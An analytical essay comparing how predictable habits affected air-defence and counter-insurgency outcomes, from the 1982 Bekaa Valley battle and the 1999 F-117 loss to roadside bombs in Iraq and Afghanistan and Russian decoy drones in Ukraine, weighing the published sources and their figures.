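Ivry's figures are consistent with each other. At intervals of three to five minutes, between 8 and 13 formations would have arrived in 40 minutes. If each had four aircraft, Syria sent between 32 and 52 aircraft and lost half or more. Ivry also told Grant about fights in which his pilots shot down two or three aircraft out of four, which fits this estimate.

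Clary partly credits the new AIM-9L, a heat-seeking missile that a pilot could fire at a target from any direction. Clarke and colleagues report that many of the early shots came from behind, where older missiles also worked, so Israel gave its senior pilots cheaper models. If so, the Syrians' confusion probably mattered more than the new missile in many of these fights.

Estimates of Syrian aircraft losses over the whole campaign are close. Grant gives 82 and Clary 85, while another chapter of *Airpower in 20th Century* gives about 90 in three days. A 1983 CIA paper credits F-15s with 40 and F-16s with 43. On 9 June, Syria claimed to have downed 35 Israeli aircraft, according to JTA's *Israel Attacks Syrian Missile Batteries in Beka Valley*, but the CIA paper lists only two Israeli attack aircraft lost in the war.

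### How many batteries Israel destroyed

The accounts disagree more about the batteries:

| Account | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Clary | 17 of 19 destroyed | 10 minutes |
| Clarke and colleagues | 16 to 19 disabled | not given |
| Grant | all 19 destroyed | within two hours |
| Ivry | 13 destroyed, with two confirmations each; 6 silent, with one each | not given |

Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as destroyed. Ten minutes might be enough for anti-radiation missiles to knock out most of the radars, while the bombing that followed took much longer. Ivry required two confirmations that each battery had been destroyed because smoke or a bad camera angle could mislead an observer. When he stopped the attack, 13 batteries had both confirmations.

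Ivry treated the other six as destroyed because each had one confirmation and nothing in the area was transmitting. But some crews had switched off working radars, so a lack of transmissions was poor evidence that a battery had been destroyed. American analysts had the same problem with Iraq in 1991. The safest reading is that Israel destroyed at least 13 batteries and silenced all 19. If the six doubtful ones included the five that had recently arrived from the Golan, Israel may have had more trouble with recently moved batteries than Clary's figure suggests.

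Ivry called off the attack that afternoon because he saw little to gain from more bombing and feared that his pilots might shoot each other down in the crowded sky. Some aircraft still waiting for targets had to drop their bombs into the sea before landing. The rest of the force could now support Israeli troops.

The four accounts are also less independent than they look. Clary worked only from published material and took the figure of 17 from an earlier study by Benjamin Lambeth. Grant relied heavily on Ivry. None of the four accounts used Syrian records, which might settle how many batteries could still have fired the next day.

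### A cover story about the E-2C

Some of the published record is deliberately misleading. Ivry writes that Israel publicised the success of the E-2C, an American-built radar aircraft, as "a cover story for other air activity we performed". Some countries came to see the aircraft as the main reason for the victory. But Ivry says that it was designed for use over the sea and had many difficulties over land, and that Israel later tried hard to sell it.

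This affects Clary's study in particular. Clary describes the E-2C as an airborne command post that tracked the MiGs from take-off, directed Israeli fighters towards them and guided bombers through gaps in the defence. Clarke and colleagues, whose sources included interviews with Israeli officials, also say the aircraft helped track Syrian fighters.

The E-2C did take part. Grant writes that it sent radar pictures to the command post in Tel Aviv from which Ivry directed the battle. So the cover story probably exaggerated a real contribution. Ivry does not say what the story was meant to hide, and though retired, he may still have reasons to conceal it.

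The evidence for the two Syrian habits holds despite the deception, but it is harder to say how much they contributed, because the public accounts leave out an unknown part of the Israeli method. If that part was a new way of jamming the missiles, for instance, better radar discipline might not have saved the crews.

### Habits, training or weapons

American intelligence put less weight on particular mistakes. *Military Lessons Learned by Israel and Syria From the War in Lebanon* (1984), a CIA memorandum prepared with other American agencies, attributes Israel's advantage mainly to leadership, training, motivation, and command and control. It also mentions initiative and the ability to get more out of weapons. The earlier CIA paper on the air battle stresses superior weapons and well-trained aircrews.

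The Syrians' predictability was partly a training problem, because better training would have stopped crews from leaving mobile batteries in place and switching on radars needlessly. According to the memorandum, Syrian pilots were still training in 1984 in the inflexible Soviet tactics that had failed in 1982.

Syria blamed its Soviet weapons. According to the memorandum, this suggested that Syria was not dealing with its real problems. But Syria had some reason to complain, because Israel could not jam the SA-6 in 1973 and could by 1982. Ivry also describes nine years of work on a system for attacking missile batteries that combined intelligence, communications, training and weapons. Israel then used twice as much jamming and chaff as its analysts thought necessary, so the attack might have succeeded even if the decoys had fooled fewer crews.

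A smaller fight two weeks later gives some idea of what less predictable crews could do. The Syrians moved new missiles into Lebanon, and a missile fired from Syria shot down a Phantom in an ambush. Ivry ordered an immediate strike and believes it hit three of the four batteries. The crews hid in villages, so drones had to follow them and wait until they came out.

Israel won this fight too, but it lost one aircraft while destroying three batteries, whereas on 9 June it had destroyed 19 without losing any. These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, and Israel had less time to prepare for the later attack. Still, the comparison suggests that Syrian habits made the 9 June attack quicker and reduced Israeli losses, although Israel's drones, jamming and training would probably have let it win anyway.

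### What Syria changed

Within days of the attack, a deputy commander of the Soviet air defences was in Damascus and six transport aircraft had delivered about 600 tons of Soviet equipment, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets resupplying mauled Syrian forces*. By 1984 Syria had new radars, an automated system to link its air defences, replacements for all its lost aircraft and long-range SA-5 missiles with Soviet crews.

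Twenty-eight U.S. Navy bombers attacked positions in Lebanon on 4 December 1983. Syrian defences shot down two and hit a third. The New York Times' *U.S. Analysts Upgrade Opinion of Syrian Units* (1983) reports that the defences were stronger and more mobile than the Americans had expected. Analysts thought the Syrians had learned to keep their radars off until they came under attack.

If the analysts were right, the Syrians had corrected both habits within 18 months, but the aircraft losses are weak evidence of this. American officials did not know which weapons had hit the aircraft, and a Lebanese source said that SA-7s, shoulder-fired heat-seeking missiles that need no radar, had shot down both. There were also no reports that the Americans had used jamming or other countermeasures, which had been central to the Israeli attack.

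Five months later the CIA memorandum found few signs that Syria had adopted new tactics or doctrine. This need not contradict the analysts of 1983, because crews can learn in a few weeks to keep a radar off, whereas training pilots to fight without a controller takes years. The memorandum predicted that some of Syria's weaknesses would take years to correct.

### Revealing the method in a limited war

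At a briefing on the evening of the attack, a former commander of the Israeli air force objected that Israel had used its best methods in a limited war, and that the other side could now prepare for them. Ivry had worried about this before the attack, because Syria might have countermeasures ready in a future full-scale war.

Ivry answered that Israel could hide some of its methods but not its ability to destroy the missiles, and that knowledge of this ability deterred its enemies. He pointed out that Israel did not have to fight another major war between 1982 and 2010, and gave the attack some of the credit. It is hard to say how much it deserves, because Israel had already made peace with Egypt in 1979, which made another war like the one in 1973 much less likely.

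The cover story may have limited the damage, since an enemy who believed it would have concentrated on countering the E-2C. Syria could also respond without knowing how the attack had worked. Ivry told Grant that the Syrian defence minister expected the next war to be fought with surface-to-surface missiles, and Ivry linked this conclusion to why Syria and Iraq bought Scud missiles. These could strike Israel without first defeating its air force.

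## Fixed routes and timings, from the F-117 lost in 1999 to roadside bombs

Predictable habits hurt the defenders in the Bekaa Valley, but over Serbia in 1999 they may have hurt the attacker. American F-117 stealth aircraft flew much the same route for four nights, and on the fourth a Serbian missile battery shot one down. Analysts have studied that loss closely, but a single event cannot show how much the route mattered. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan left records of tens of thousands of roadside bombs, many aimed at patrols and convoys on known roads, and researchers can analyse those records statistically.

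### How an old battery hit a stealth aircraft

On the evening of 27 March 1999, Lieutenant Colonel Darrell Zelko was flying his F-117 back to Aviano in Italy after bombing a target near Belgrade. The Aviationist's *25 Years Ago Today* (2024) reports that the 3rd Battalion of Yugoslavia's 250th Air Defence Missile Brigade fired a series of SA-3 missiles, one of which hit the aircraft. It was the first stealth aircraft lost in combat. Zelko ejected, and a rescue team picked him up before dawn.

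Stealth shortens the distance at which a radar can detect an aircraft, but not to zero. Detection range varies with the fourth root of the radar cross-section. If a stealth aircraft has one ten-thousandth of a normal fighter's cross-section (an invented figure), a radar that tracks the fighter at 150 km can still track the stealth aircraft at 15 km. The Serbian crew apparently fired from about 13 km away.

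Turning makes the aircraft easier to see on radar. Lambeth reports that experts at Lockheed Martin, which built the F-117, thought a standard turn could increase its radar cross-section a hundredfold or more. In the example above, a hundredfold increase would raise the tracking range from 15 km to about 47 km. The pilots had so little airspace over Yugoslavia that they could not avoid turning.

The crew also needed to know when to look. Low-frequency radars are usually too imprecise to guide a missile, but stealth shaping works less well against their long waves. Former F-117 pilots told reporters that such radars could detect the aircraft from the side or from directly below. American aircraft had earlier tried to destroy three of these radars but bombed the wrong points. Lambeth also thinks that observers in Italy must have reported the take-off from Aviano, and that the bomb Zelko dropped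 near Belgrade gave the defenders another clue.

With this warning, the crew could keep their transmissions short. According to The National Interest's *How America's F-117 Stealth Fighter Was Blown Out of the Sky* (2020), they anticipated the flight path and switched on their radar several times for 20 seconds each. An aircraft flying at 900 km/h covers 5 km in that time. Most Serbian crews survived by transmitting as little as possible, so switching on repeatedly was risky. Press reports of the U.S. Air Force's inquiry differ, describing an SA-3 that was not working in its normal radar-guided mode. The crew may have used radar to find the aircraft and another method to steer the missile, but neither account confirms this.

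### Routes, jammers, leaks and luck

A repeated route helps a battery with a short reach more than one with a long reach. Suppose an F-117 can cross a 200 km front at any point and a battery can hit it only within 13 km. The battery covers 26 km of the front, so a random route brings the aircraft within reach 13 per cent of the time. If the aircraft keeps to one corridor, the crew can move the battery underneath it. Serbian commanders were free to do this because, according to a history article from Edwards Air Force Base, battalion commanders could disperse their units and choose their own targets.

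Lambeth lists the repeated route as one of three alleged American errors. NATO's commander had banned flights over Bosnia to protect the Dayton Accords, the 1995 agreement that ended the war there. The ban left few ways into Serbia. Three days after the F-117 was lost, analysts suggested to the Los Angeles Times (1999) that the Yugoslavs had clustered their radars along likely NATO routes.

A second explanation is that the F-117 had too little support. Accounts agree on this but differ on the details:

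- Lambeth reports that an EA-6B Prowler, a jamming aircraft, was 80 to 100 miles away and badly aligned with the Serbian radars. Commanders had also recalled the F-16s that carried anti-radiation missiles, and intelligence aircraft had reportedly lost track of three or four batteries.
- A book description on PaperBackSwap calls this the only night of the campaign on which F-117s entered Serbia without Prowlers.
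- The blog peripheryanalysis, in *“Something Wicked” Came…*, blames bad weather for grounding the Prowlers.

The first two versions are compatible if a distant, misaligned jammer counts as no jammer.

The same blog gives a version of the third explanation, that Serbia knew NATO's plans. It says Yugoslav signals units had broken into NATO radio channels and worked out basic flight patterns. This is weak evidence, and the Serbs may not have needed a leak. General John Jumper, who commanded American air forces in Europe, said that NATO never allowed attacks on the most troublesome warning radars in Montenegro, so the Serbs usually knew when attacks were coming.

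The last explanation is luck. Aviation Week's *Pentagon Gets Lock On F-117 Shootdown* lists "spectacularly good luck" alongside the missing battery, the misplaced jammer and the repeated route. The Air Force had some reason to blame luck and correctable errors rather than a weakness in the aircraft, and the Serbian crew had reason to stress their skill.

F-117s had flown the route on three earlier nights without loss. The missile crew may have needed those nights to learn the route, but if the jammers were missing only on the fourth night, their absence would explain the timing equally well. To separate the two causes, NATO would have had to fly the old route with full jamming on some nights and a new route without jamming on others.

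The F-117 was lost within the first four nights of a 78-night campaign. If the loss had been equally likely on every night, the chance of it happening that early would have been about 5 per cent. This is slight evidence that the early nights were more dangerous, though it doesn't explain why. An F-117 pilot said in 2020 that a Serbian missile had hit a second F-117 in late April and that the aircraft had returned to base. If that is true, luck is a less convincing explanation for the first hit.

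NATO's reinforcements after the loss included 24 more F-16s with anti-radiation missiles and six more Prowlers, according to *Shrewd Serb Tactics Downed Stealth Jet, U.S. Inquiry Shows*, a 1999 press report. NATO wanted them mainly to protect ordinary aircraft. It also attacked the links between Serbian radars, destroying a telephone exchange in Pristina and a microwave relay station elsewhere in Kosovo. F-117s kept flying until the end of the campaign, and Serbia shot down no more of them. NATO made these changes close together, so the later record cannot show which of them helped.

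### Why patrols fall into patterns

Ground troops in Iraq and Afghanistan often had less choice of route than the F-117 pilots. A base needs regular deliveries of food and fuel, and only a few roads may lead to it. StrategyPage's *The Weather Today Is Explosive With Light Ambushes In The Afternoon* (2016) notes that convoys in Afghanistan often had to use particular roads, unless the ground was flat enough to drive across country. Shifts tend to change at set hours so guards can rest. Every patrol has to leave and return through a gate, where people outside can watch it.

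Declassified American records from Afghanistan, used in *Rebel Capacity, Intelligence Gathering, and Combat Tactics* (Sonin and Wright, 2024), include cases of suspected insurgents watching patrols, changes of guard and movements in and out of bases. In 2006 soldiers detected at least one such case in 70 of the country's 398 districts.

If soldiers always respond to a bomb by stopping, sealing off the area and waiting for specialists, an attacker also knows where they will be for the next hour or more. A fake bomb can produce the same reaction, much as a decoy makes a radar crew transmit. Sonin and Wright suggest that insurgents may have used fakes to learn about troop movements and equipment, or to draw soldiers away from somewhere else. The records include where soldiers found fakes, but not why insurgents planted them.

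### Attacks close together in place and time

In *Space Time Dynamics of Insurgent Activity in Iraq* (2008), Townsley, Johnson and Ratcliffe tested whether one roadside bomb made another nearby more likely. The three criminologists had earlier found that the risk to neighbouring homes rises for a few weeks after a burglary. Their Iraqi data contained 2,168 incidents from 4 February to 30 April 2004, including 916 roadside bombs or similar devices.

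They compared each of the 916 attacks with every other, which gives 419,070 pairs, and counted how many pairs fell within a given distance and number of days. Then they shuffled the dates among the attacks 999 times and counted again. Shuffling doesn't change the locations, so a road that is always dangerous produces about as many close pairs in the shuffled data as in the real data. An excess of close pairs in the real data therefore means that risk rose temporarily.

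They found such an excess, and the risk of another attack was highest within 1 km and two days of the last one. Testing so many combinations of distance and time would produce a few false positives, but the significant results were concentrated at short distances and times, as they would be if the clustering were real. The size of the effect is harder to judge, because the study shows the ratios of observed to expected pairs only as shading on a chart. The researchers also kept their most detailed results secret so that insurgents could not adapt to them.

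Braithwaite and Johnson (2014), in *The Battle for Baghdad*, asked how much of the pattern came from the places themselves. They divided Baghdad into 3,456 squares of 1 km by 1 km and recorded 666 explosions over the first 26 weeks of 2005. A statistical model then estimated how each feature of a square changed the odds of at least one explosion there in a given week:

| Feature | Odds multiplied by |
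|---|---|
| Major road, compared with no road | 7.1 |
| Each explosion in the same square a week earlier | 2.4 |
| Each explosion in the same square two weeks earlier | 2.0 |
| Each explosion in a neighbouring square a week earlier | about 1.4 |
| Each search operation in the same square a week earlier | 1.6 |
| Square inside the airport garrison | 0.07 |

The figure for neighbouring squares is converted from the study's weighted average over all eight neighbours. The study's abstract lists garrisons among the places where violence is most likely, but the model's results show the opposite.

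Even with the larger effects, an explosion in any given square remained unlikely. The data cover nearly 90,000 combinations of square and week, and fewer than 1 per cent had an explosion. If a square's weekly risk is 0.7 per cent, an explosion there raises it to about 1.7 per cent the following week. A commander who closed every road for a week after an attack would usually be closing one that would not have been attacked again that week.

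Braithwaite and Johnson conclude that fixed features such as roads and population explain most of the pattern. They compared models using a score that rewards accuracy and penalises complexity, where lower is better. The model with fixed features alone scored 5,734, and adding recent attacks and search operations lowered the score to 5,538. They call this improvement marginal, but statisticians usually treat a difference of more than about 10 as strong evidence, so the recent events did add information beyond the fixed features.

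### Did the attackers learn patrol patterns?

Townsley and colleagues prefer an explanation in which attackers need no knowledge of patrols. Attackers with explosives hidden nearby may strike several times within a short distance, to avoid carrying them far, and then leave before troops respond. This would produce a burst of attacks within a kilometre and a few days of each other. But troop movements could produce a similar burst, for instance if a unit used one road heavily for a week, and the researchers say they cannot determine the cause from their data.

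The road figures from Baghdad are also ambiguous. Attackers may target major roads because they are easy to reach or because troops use them so often. In the second case, the limited road network makes the troops predictable, and an attacker can expect them to come without learning a timetable.

Attack counts alone can also mislead. If 100 patrols a week use one road and suffer ten attacks, while ten patrols use another and suffer two, the second road is twice as dangerous per patrol. Neither study of Iraq had the patrol records needed to calculate this risk.

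Sonin and Wright provide better evidence of learning. They used weather, soil and opium prices to estimate how much money insurgents in each Afghan district could raise from opium each year between 2006 and 2014. They compared the 70 districts where soldiers had detected watchers in 2006 with the rest. More money should buy better-planned attacks, but mainly where insurgents know what the troops are doing.

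The results mostly fit this prediction. In the watched districts, attacks clustered more by time of day and location when there was more opium money. Elsewhere there was no clear effect on either. The extra effect of a typical rise in opium potential in the watched districts was about 0.2 standard deviations for timing and 0.48 for location. Coalition casualties also rose more with opium money in these districts. The timing and location results are less certain than the casualty result, because neither is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level when the researchers compare each district only with itself in other years.

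Soldiers could detect watchers only where they were present, so the districts where they did so may simply have been those with more patrols and bases. The records also do not link particular watchers to particular attacks. Still, a shortage of roads alone would not explain why extra money had a stronger effect where soldiers had detected watchers.

Insurgents can also watch a patrol instead of predicting it. In Sonin and Wright's theoretical model, the government protects some targets at random and the insurgents then gather imperfect information about which ones. If half the targets are protected, an attacker who chooses blindly finds an unprotected one half the time. If lookouts are right 80 per cent of the time, an attacker who picks a target they report as unprotected succeeds in finding one 80 per cent of the time. Randomness does not prevent this, because the lookouts are observing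 the government's current choice. A lookout who sees a patrol leave the gate can send a warning ahead even if the patrol has never used that route before.

Researchers also disagree about how far each side reacted to the other. Braithwaite and Johnson's earlier study, *Space Time Modeling of Insurgency and Counterinsurgency in Iraq*, found that coalition operations followed bomb attacks somewhat more often than expected by chance. Their later paper adds that bomb attacks did not follow coalition operations in the same way. If operations did tend to follow attacks, attackers could expect troops to arrive after a blast. But *Space-Time Granger Analysis of the War in Iraq*, by Linke and colleagues, found that each side reacted to the other in leaked war records from 2004 to 2009.

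### Jammers, new triggers and new vehicles

Roadside bombs killed 145 coalition troops in Iraq in the first half of 2004, according to *Counter-IED Analysis* by CNA, an American research organisation that worked on the problem. By 2006 insurgents were using more than 3,000 bombs a month against coalition forces there. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the U.S. Congress, attributed more than 60 per cent of American combat casualties in Iraq and half of those in Afghanistan to bombs, counting from October 2001.

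At first insurgents set off most of the bombs by radio, so American forces fitted vehicles with jammers. A jammer blocks only certain radio signals, so attackers can get around it with another kind of trigger. In August 2007 the Congressional Research Service (2007) described triggers that resisted the jammers better. Its February 2008 update, *Improvised Explosive Devices (IEDs) in Iraq and Afghanistan* (2008), says that insurgents adapted quickly to countermeasures.

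The United States also began buying vehicles built to withstand explosions. Trebbi, Weese and colleagues (2017), in *Insurgent Learning*, put their cost at about $50 billion from 2007, on top of $2.3 billion for one jammer programme and roughly $4 billion a year for research and development. They then examined whether the bombs had become less effective in Afghanistan between 2006 and 2014.

Their records contain 36,681 explosions and 43,420 bombs that troops neutralised, so about 46 per cent of the recorded bombs went off. This share did not fall over the period. Bombs that exploded were as damaging at the end as at the beginning, and coalition casualty rates showed no net change. The casualty rate for Afghan forces rose slightly. The number of attacks could still change while these rates stayed flat. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011) studied that separate question, using the gaps between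 early fatal attacks to estimate how quickly later ones would follow.

Trebbi and colleagues explain the flat rates by arguing that both sides improved. In their model, an attack succeeds with probability *A*/(*A* + *D*), where *A* is the insurgents' capability and *D* is the government's. If both equal 1, half the attacks succeed, and the share stays the same if both double. If only the insurgents' capability doubles, the share rises to two-thirds. On this view, the American spending prevented losses from rising.

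Stronger vehicles should reduce casualties if nothing else changes, so the flat rates suggest that insurgents adapted or that more of the bombs hit troops on foot. The rates would also be flat if the countermeasures had achieved little and the insurgents had not improved, but this is less likely.

A test of one countermeasure gives more direct evidence that some of them worked. In 2004 a Marine officer gave CNA analysts four months of data on when bombs had exploded, with and without a tactic that remains secret. The analyst Ed Michlovich removed the data from periods when the tactic was in use and had a computer fill the gaps 1,000 times with samples from the remaining data. The simulated number of explosions was consistently higher than the real one. Commanders then tripled the use of the tactic in Iraq. The comparison is fair only if the periods with the tactic were otherwise as dangerous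 as those without it. CNA does not give the size of the reduction.

### Whether varying the route helped

StrategyPage credits similar analysis with making convoys much safer. Intelligence staff mapped bombs and ambushes, predicted where the next ones would come, and sent convoys another way. They could often predict the insurgents' movements too. The article gives no casualty figures, and better vehicles or more searches could also have made convoys safer. CNA's Mary Lauer used similar maps in Afghanistan to help planners decide where to concentrate searches, which can be done even where convoys have no alternative road.

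Otherwise, the evidence for varying routes is mostly theoretical. The dissertation *Using Operational Patterns to Influence Attacker Decisions on a Contested Transportation Network* models an attacker who watches convoys and chooses targets accordingly. It treats the schedule as a way to shape what the attacker expects, so a planner might deliberately show a pattern and then break it. A field test would need to compare losses per trip between similar convoys on fixed and varied routes.

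Varying the route seems to have limits. If a convoy chooses at random between two roads, an ambush party on one of them misses it half the time. But a bomb can stay in place for days, and if the convoy travels daily and nobody clears the roads, it has an 87.5 per cent chance of using the road with the bomb at least once in three days. Random routes therefore work better when engineers search the roads between trips, but searching two roads takes about twice as much work as searching one, and the search teams can also become predictable.

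A second road may also be too weak for heavy vehicles, or longer, which exposes the convoy for more time. Where there is only one road, planners can still vary the hour, but fuel has to arrive before the base runs out. As with missile batteries, friendly units need to know the plan, and helicopter crews and medical teams find it harder to help a convoy whose plan keeps changing.

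## Drones and decoys against air defences in the Russia–Ukraine war

In Ukraine, each army can send drones to study the other's air defences and loses little if a crew shoots one down, whereas insurgents in Afghanistan needed lookouts near a base to learn when patrols left. Since 2024 Russia has studied Ukraine's defences on a very large scale by flying cheap decoys among its attack drones.

### What a probing drone gains

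A drone flying towards a defended area can provoke a radar crew into transmitting or draw a missile, as earlier decoys did over the Bekaa Valley and Iraq. A mobile gun team that shoots at it reveals its own position. A drone with a camera or a radio receiver can also send back what it detects, even if nobody reacts.

The same drone can serve several purposes, but each would leave different evidence:

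| Purpose | Method | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Find radars, launchers and gun teams, so that later weapons can hit or avoid them | Strikes on positions that drones had just seen |
| Saturation | Send more targets at once than the crews can engage | A larger share of armed weapons getting through in big raids |
| Attrition | Make the defender use missiles faster than it can replace them | Records of missiles fired at decoys |

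Ukraine keeps most of these records secret. Analysts infer Russia's aims from the public evidence, which consists of wreckage, official counts of launches and interceptions, and the routes drones flew. Wreckage is the hardest to dispute, but it shows only what a drone carried.

### Russian bait in 2022

Russia used target drones as decoys in the first week of the invasion. Bronk, Reynolds and Watling (2022), in *The Russian Air War and Ukrainian Requirements for Air Defence*, report that these drones, which they call E-96M, and jamming together disrupted Ukraine's S-300 and SA-11 missile batteries, especially north of Kyiv. The batteries began to recover within two or three days, as crews reset their radars and moved. By then the jamming was also blocking Russian troops' radios, so Russia reduced it. Because Russia used decoys and jamming together, the effect of the decoys alone cannot be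 determined from the study.

Most of the mobile batteries survived because Ukraine had moved them shortly before the first strikes, after warnings from partner states. At that time, Russia needed at least 48 hours to turn an agent's report of a battery's position into a missile strike, and its missiles often hit the reported position after the battery had left. If a battery moves at random times, once a day on average, the chance that it is still in place is about 14 per cent after 48 hours but 98 per cent after half an hour. Mapping mobile batteries was therefore of little use until Russia could strike faster.

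In March Russian fighters patrolled at 30,000 to 50,000 feet to bait Ukrainian crews into switching on their radars, then fired anti-radiation missiles at any that did. Su-25 attack aircraft then flew in low to attack the battery with rockets. Ukrainian commanders told Bronk and colleagues that the anti-radiation missiles had destroyed some batteries, but that none of the Su-25 attacks had succeeded.

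After April, Russian troops used Orlan-10 reconnaissance drones to make Ukrainian air-defence batteries reveal their positions. They then jammed each battery long enough for artillery or missiles to hit it. Ukraine had to move its SA-11s and SA-8s back from the front, which let Russian aircraft fly higher there. The study relies on Ukrainian interviews, but officers had little reason to invent a withdrawal that helped the enemy.

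### Gerbera and other cheap decoys

In September 2022 Russia began using the Shahed, an Iranian-designed, propeller-driven attack drone with a warhead of up to about 40 kg. Later that year Russia made plans to mix decoys with armed drones, according to a person familiar with Russian drone production cited in the Associated Press' *Operation False Target*.

Decoys had become common by autumn 2024, according to Terzi and Khomovska of the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research centre. Russia launched up to 800 drones a month from January to August, and from September the monthly total reached nearly 2,500. The best-known decoy is the Gerbera, a simplified plywood-and-foam relative of the Shahed. Some decoys carried a camera and a Ukrainian SIM card, so they could send pictures back over Ukraine's mobile network.

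In 2024, a spokesman for HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, described two types of drone that Russia used to locate air defences. One type, he says in Ukrinform's *Ukraine's intel tells of Russia's drones used to locate air defenses*, flew with groups of Shaheds and photographed gun teams. The other carried little or no explosive, but crews on the ground could not distinguish it from an armed drone, so they had to shoot it down, which revealed their positions to Russia. The Express Tribune's *Russia's innovative drone tactics target Ukraine's air defences* reports that the drones cost as little as $10,000 each.

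HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, has photographed wrecked decoys. The photographs are good evidence of how Russia builds the decoys, but weaker evidence that it uses them to map air defences, because a camera in the wreckage does not prove that anyone used its images to attack a gun team.

The share of decoys in each raid is uncertain because launch totals usually count decoys and armed drones together. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, estimated that Russia was making 2,700 Shaheds and almost as many decoys a month, so close to half were decoys. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was 5,100 Shaheds and 2,500 decoys a month, or about a third decoys. Even if both estimates are right, the share in a particular raid could be different, because Russia could store decoys for some raids and leave them out of others.

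Decoys also make the defence look more successful. At least in 2024, Ukraine's figures for drones stopped included drones that disappeared from tracking as well as those that crews shot down. An unarmed decoy that ran out of fuel over a field could therefore count as stopped. If a raid had 67 armed drones and 33 decoys, and only ten drones, all armed, got through, the official figure would be 90 per cent stopped, but the figure for armed drones alone would be 85 per cent.

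Associated Press' *Investigation reveals a Russian factory's plan to mix decoys* found, based on Ukrainian briefings, that fewer than 6 per cent of drones had hit a discernible target since late July 2024. That figure counts decoys as well as armed drones. If a third of the drones were decoys, the hit rate for armed drones could be as high as 9 per cent.

### What the decoys cost in missiles

Russia launched 2,500 drones in the week of 11–17 May 2026, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), an analysis for the Ukrainian data-journalism site Texty. If a third of them were decoys and Ukraine had fired one Patriot PAC-3 MSE missile at each decoy, it would have used more than 800 missiles, while the manufacturer made about 620 in all of 2025.

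Ukraine avoids spending expensive missiles on decoys by using the cheapest weapon that can do the job. Terzi and Khomovska put the cost of a PAC-3 MSE, a Patriot interceptor, at about $4 million, the price of 400 decoys. A German-made Gepard anti-aircraft gun needs roughly ten rounds, at about $600 each, to shoot down a Shahed. Mobile teams with machine guns, light cannon and shoulder-fired missiles made more than 80 per cent of the shoot-downs in the first half of 2024, but their average share over the whole year was no more than about 40 per cent.

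The lower share suggests that Ukraine had to rely more on other defences, but these included helicopters and jamming as well as expensive missiles. In February 2025 President Zelensky described a call from a commander who had run out of Patriot missiles. This does not show that decoys had used them up, because Patriot's main task is to stop ballistic missiles. There is no public count of missiles fired at decoys, so the evidence for attrition consists mainly of prices, production figures and general reports of shortages.

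There is better evidence that Russia tries to saturate the defence. Terzi and Khomovska describe raids in which the first drones and decoys trigger a response from the defenders, Russia adjusts the routes, and later waves arrive with missiles. The share of drones stopped fell from 97 per cent in January 2025 to 81 per cent in December, as raids grew. But Russia had also improved the Shahed and flown some drones at an altitude of 3 to 4 km, beyond the reach of most machine guns, so the fall cannot be attributed to larger raids alone.

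Russian drones also fly predictable routes. Terzi and Khomovska found that routes from particular launch sites soon became standard, partly because the drones had to avoid Russia's own air defences. Ukrainian gun teams wait along these routes. Russia may accept the losses because a stream of drones through one corridor can overwhelm the few teams beneath it, as the British bomber stream overwhelmed German night-fighter boxes. Maps of the routes show this concentration but don't prove that Russia chose it for this reason.

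### Interceptor drones and jet-powered drones

Interceptor drones gave Ukraine a cheaper way to respond. An operator steers a small, fast drone into the target, usually using its camera. One model, the Taras-P, costs about $1,600. Terzi and Khomovska report that 281 of them, costing $450,000 in total, had brought down 258 Russian drones worth about $25 million by June 2025. That would be a 92 per cent success rate, which seems high for a new weapon, so the count may leave out some failed flights.

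In the decoy game, a cheap interceptor reduces *c*, the defender's loss from responding to a decoy. When a $1,600 interceptor destroys a $10,000 decoy, the defender spends less than the attacker loses. The crew can then respond every time without giving the attacker much to exploit.

Ukraine expanded its use of interceptors in the spring of 2026. Harasym and colleagues report that the interceptors flew nearly 55 per cent more combat sorties in March than in February and had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May. Russian launches then declined. The article treats the decline as a Ukrainian success, but Russia may also have held drones back or shifted production to a new type.

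That new type had a jet engine. Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, while the share that Ukraine intercepted fell. In October it launched more than 4,000, along with 4,740 propeller-driven drones, according to a Ukrainian air force spokesman quoted in *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026). Jet-powered drones had grown from a small minority to nearly half of the total in four months.

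Ukraine's military intelligence agency (HUR) calls the jet-powered Geran-4 a countermeasure to interceptor drones (Born, 2026, *The Russian Drone Threat 2026–2027*, in Ukrainian). The later Geran-5 cruises at 450 to 600 km/h and can fly as high as 6 km. A hypothetical interceptor flying at 300 km/h can chase a Shahed flying at 170 km/h and try again if it misses. Against a drone flying at 500 km/h, it has to start ahead of the target and gets only one attempt.

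Russia learned which response Ukraine was expanding and changed the drone so that it no longer worked well. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate this. They are Ukrainian journalists criticising their own government, so their report of a falling interception rate is more credible than a reassuring official report would be.

The official figures are hard to reconcile with it. *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day*, from the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that Ukraine destroyed more than 8,000 drones and missiles in October. The air force counted about 8,740 long-range drones launched, which suggests that Ukraine stopped about 90 per cent. But the 8,000 includes missiles and may include small reconnaissance drones shot down near the front, so the two totals may not be comparable. Ukraine also has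 reasons to reassure its citizens about interceptions and to impress its allies with the size of the threat, while Russia has reasons to exaggerate its hits.

### A decoy with a warhead

In November 2026 HUR described the Gerbera-2, based on recovered wreckage. It is a larger version of the Gerbera decoy, with a 25 kg warhead, a range of 1,200 km and a rear-facing camera to spot approaching interceptors. HUR reported that one armed example had come down on the Polish coast in September.

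Whether a crew should engage a suspected decoy depends on the cost of the response and the chance that the drone is armed. Suppose an armed drone that nobody engages does $500,000 of damage on average, and any response stops it 80 per cent of the time. Both figures are invented. Engaging an armed drone then saves $400,000 on average, so a response is worthwhile when its cost is less than $400,000 multiplied by the chance that the drone is armed:

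| Response | Cost | Lowest chance of a warhead that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor drone | $1,600 | 0.4% |
| Ten Gepard rounds | $6,000 | 1.5% |
| Medium-range missile (invented price) | $300,000 | 75% |
| PAC-3 MSE | $4 million | Never |

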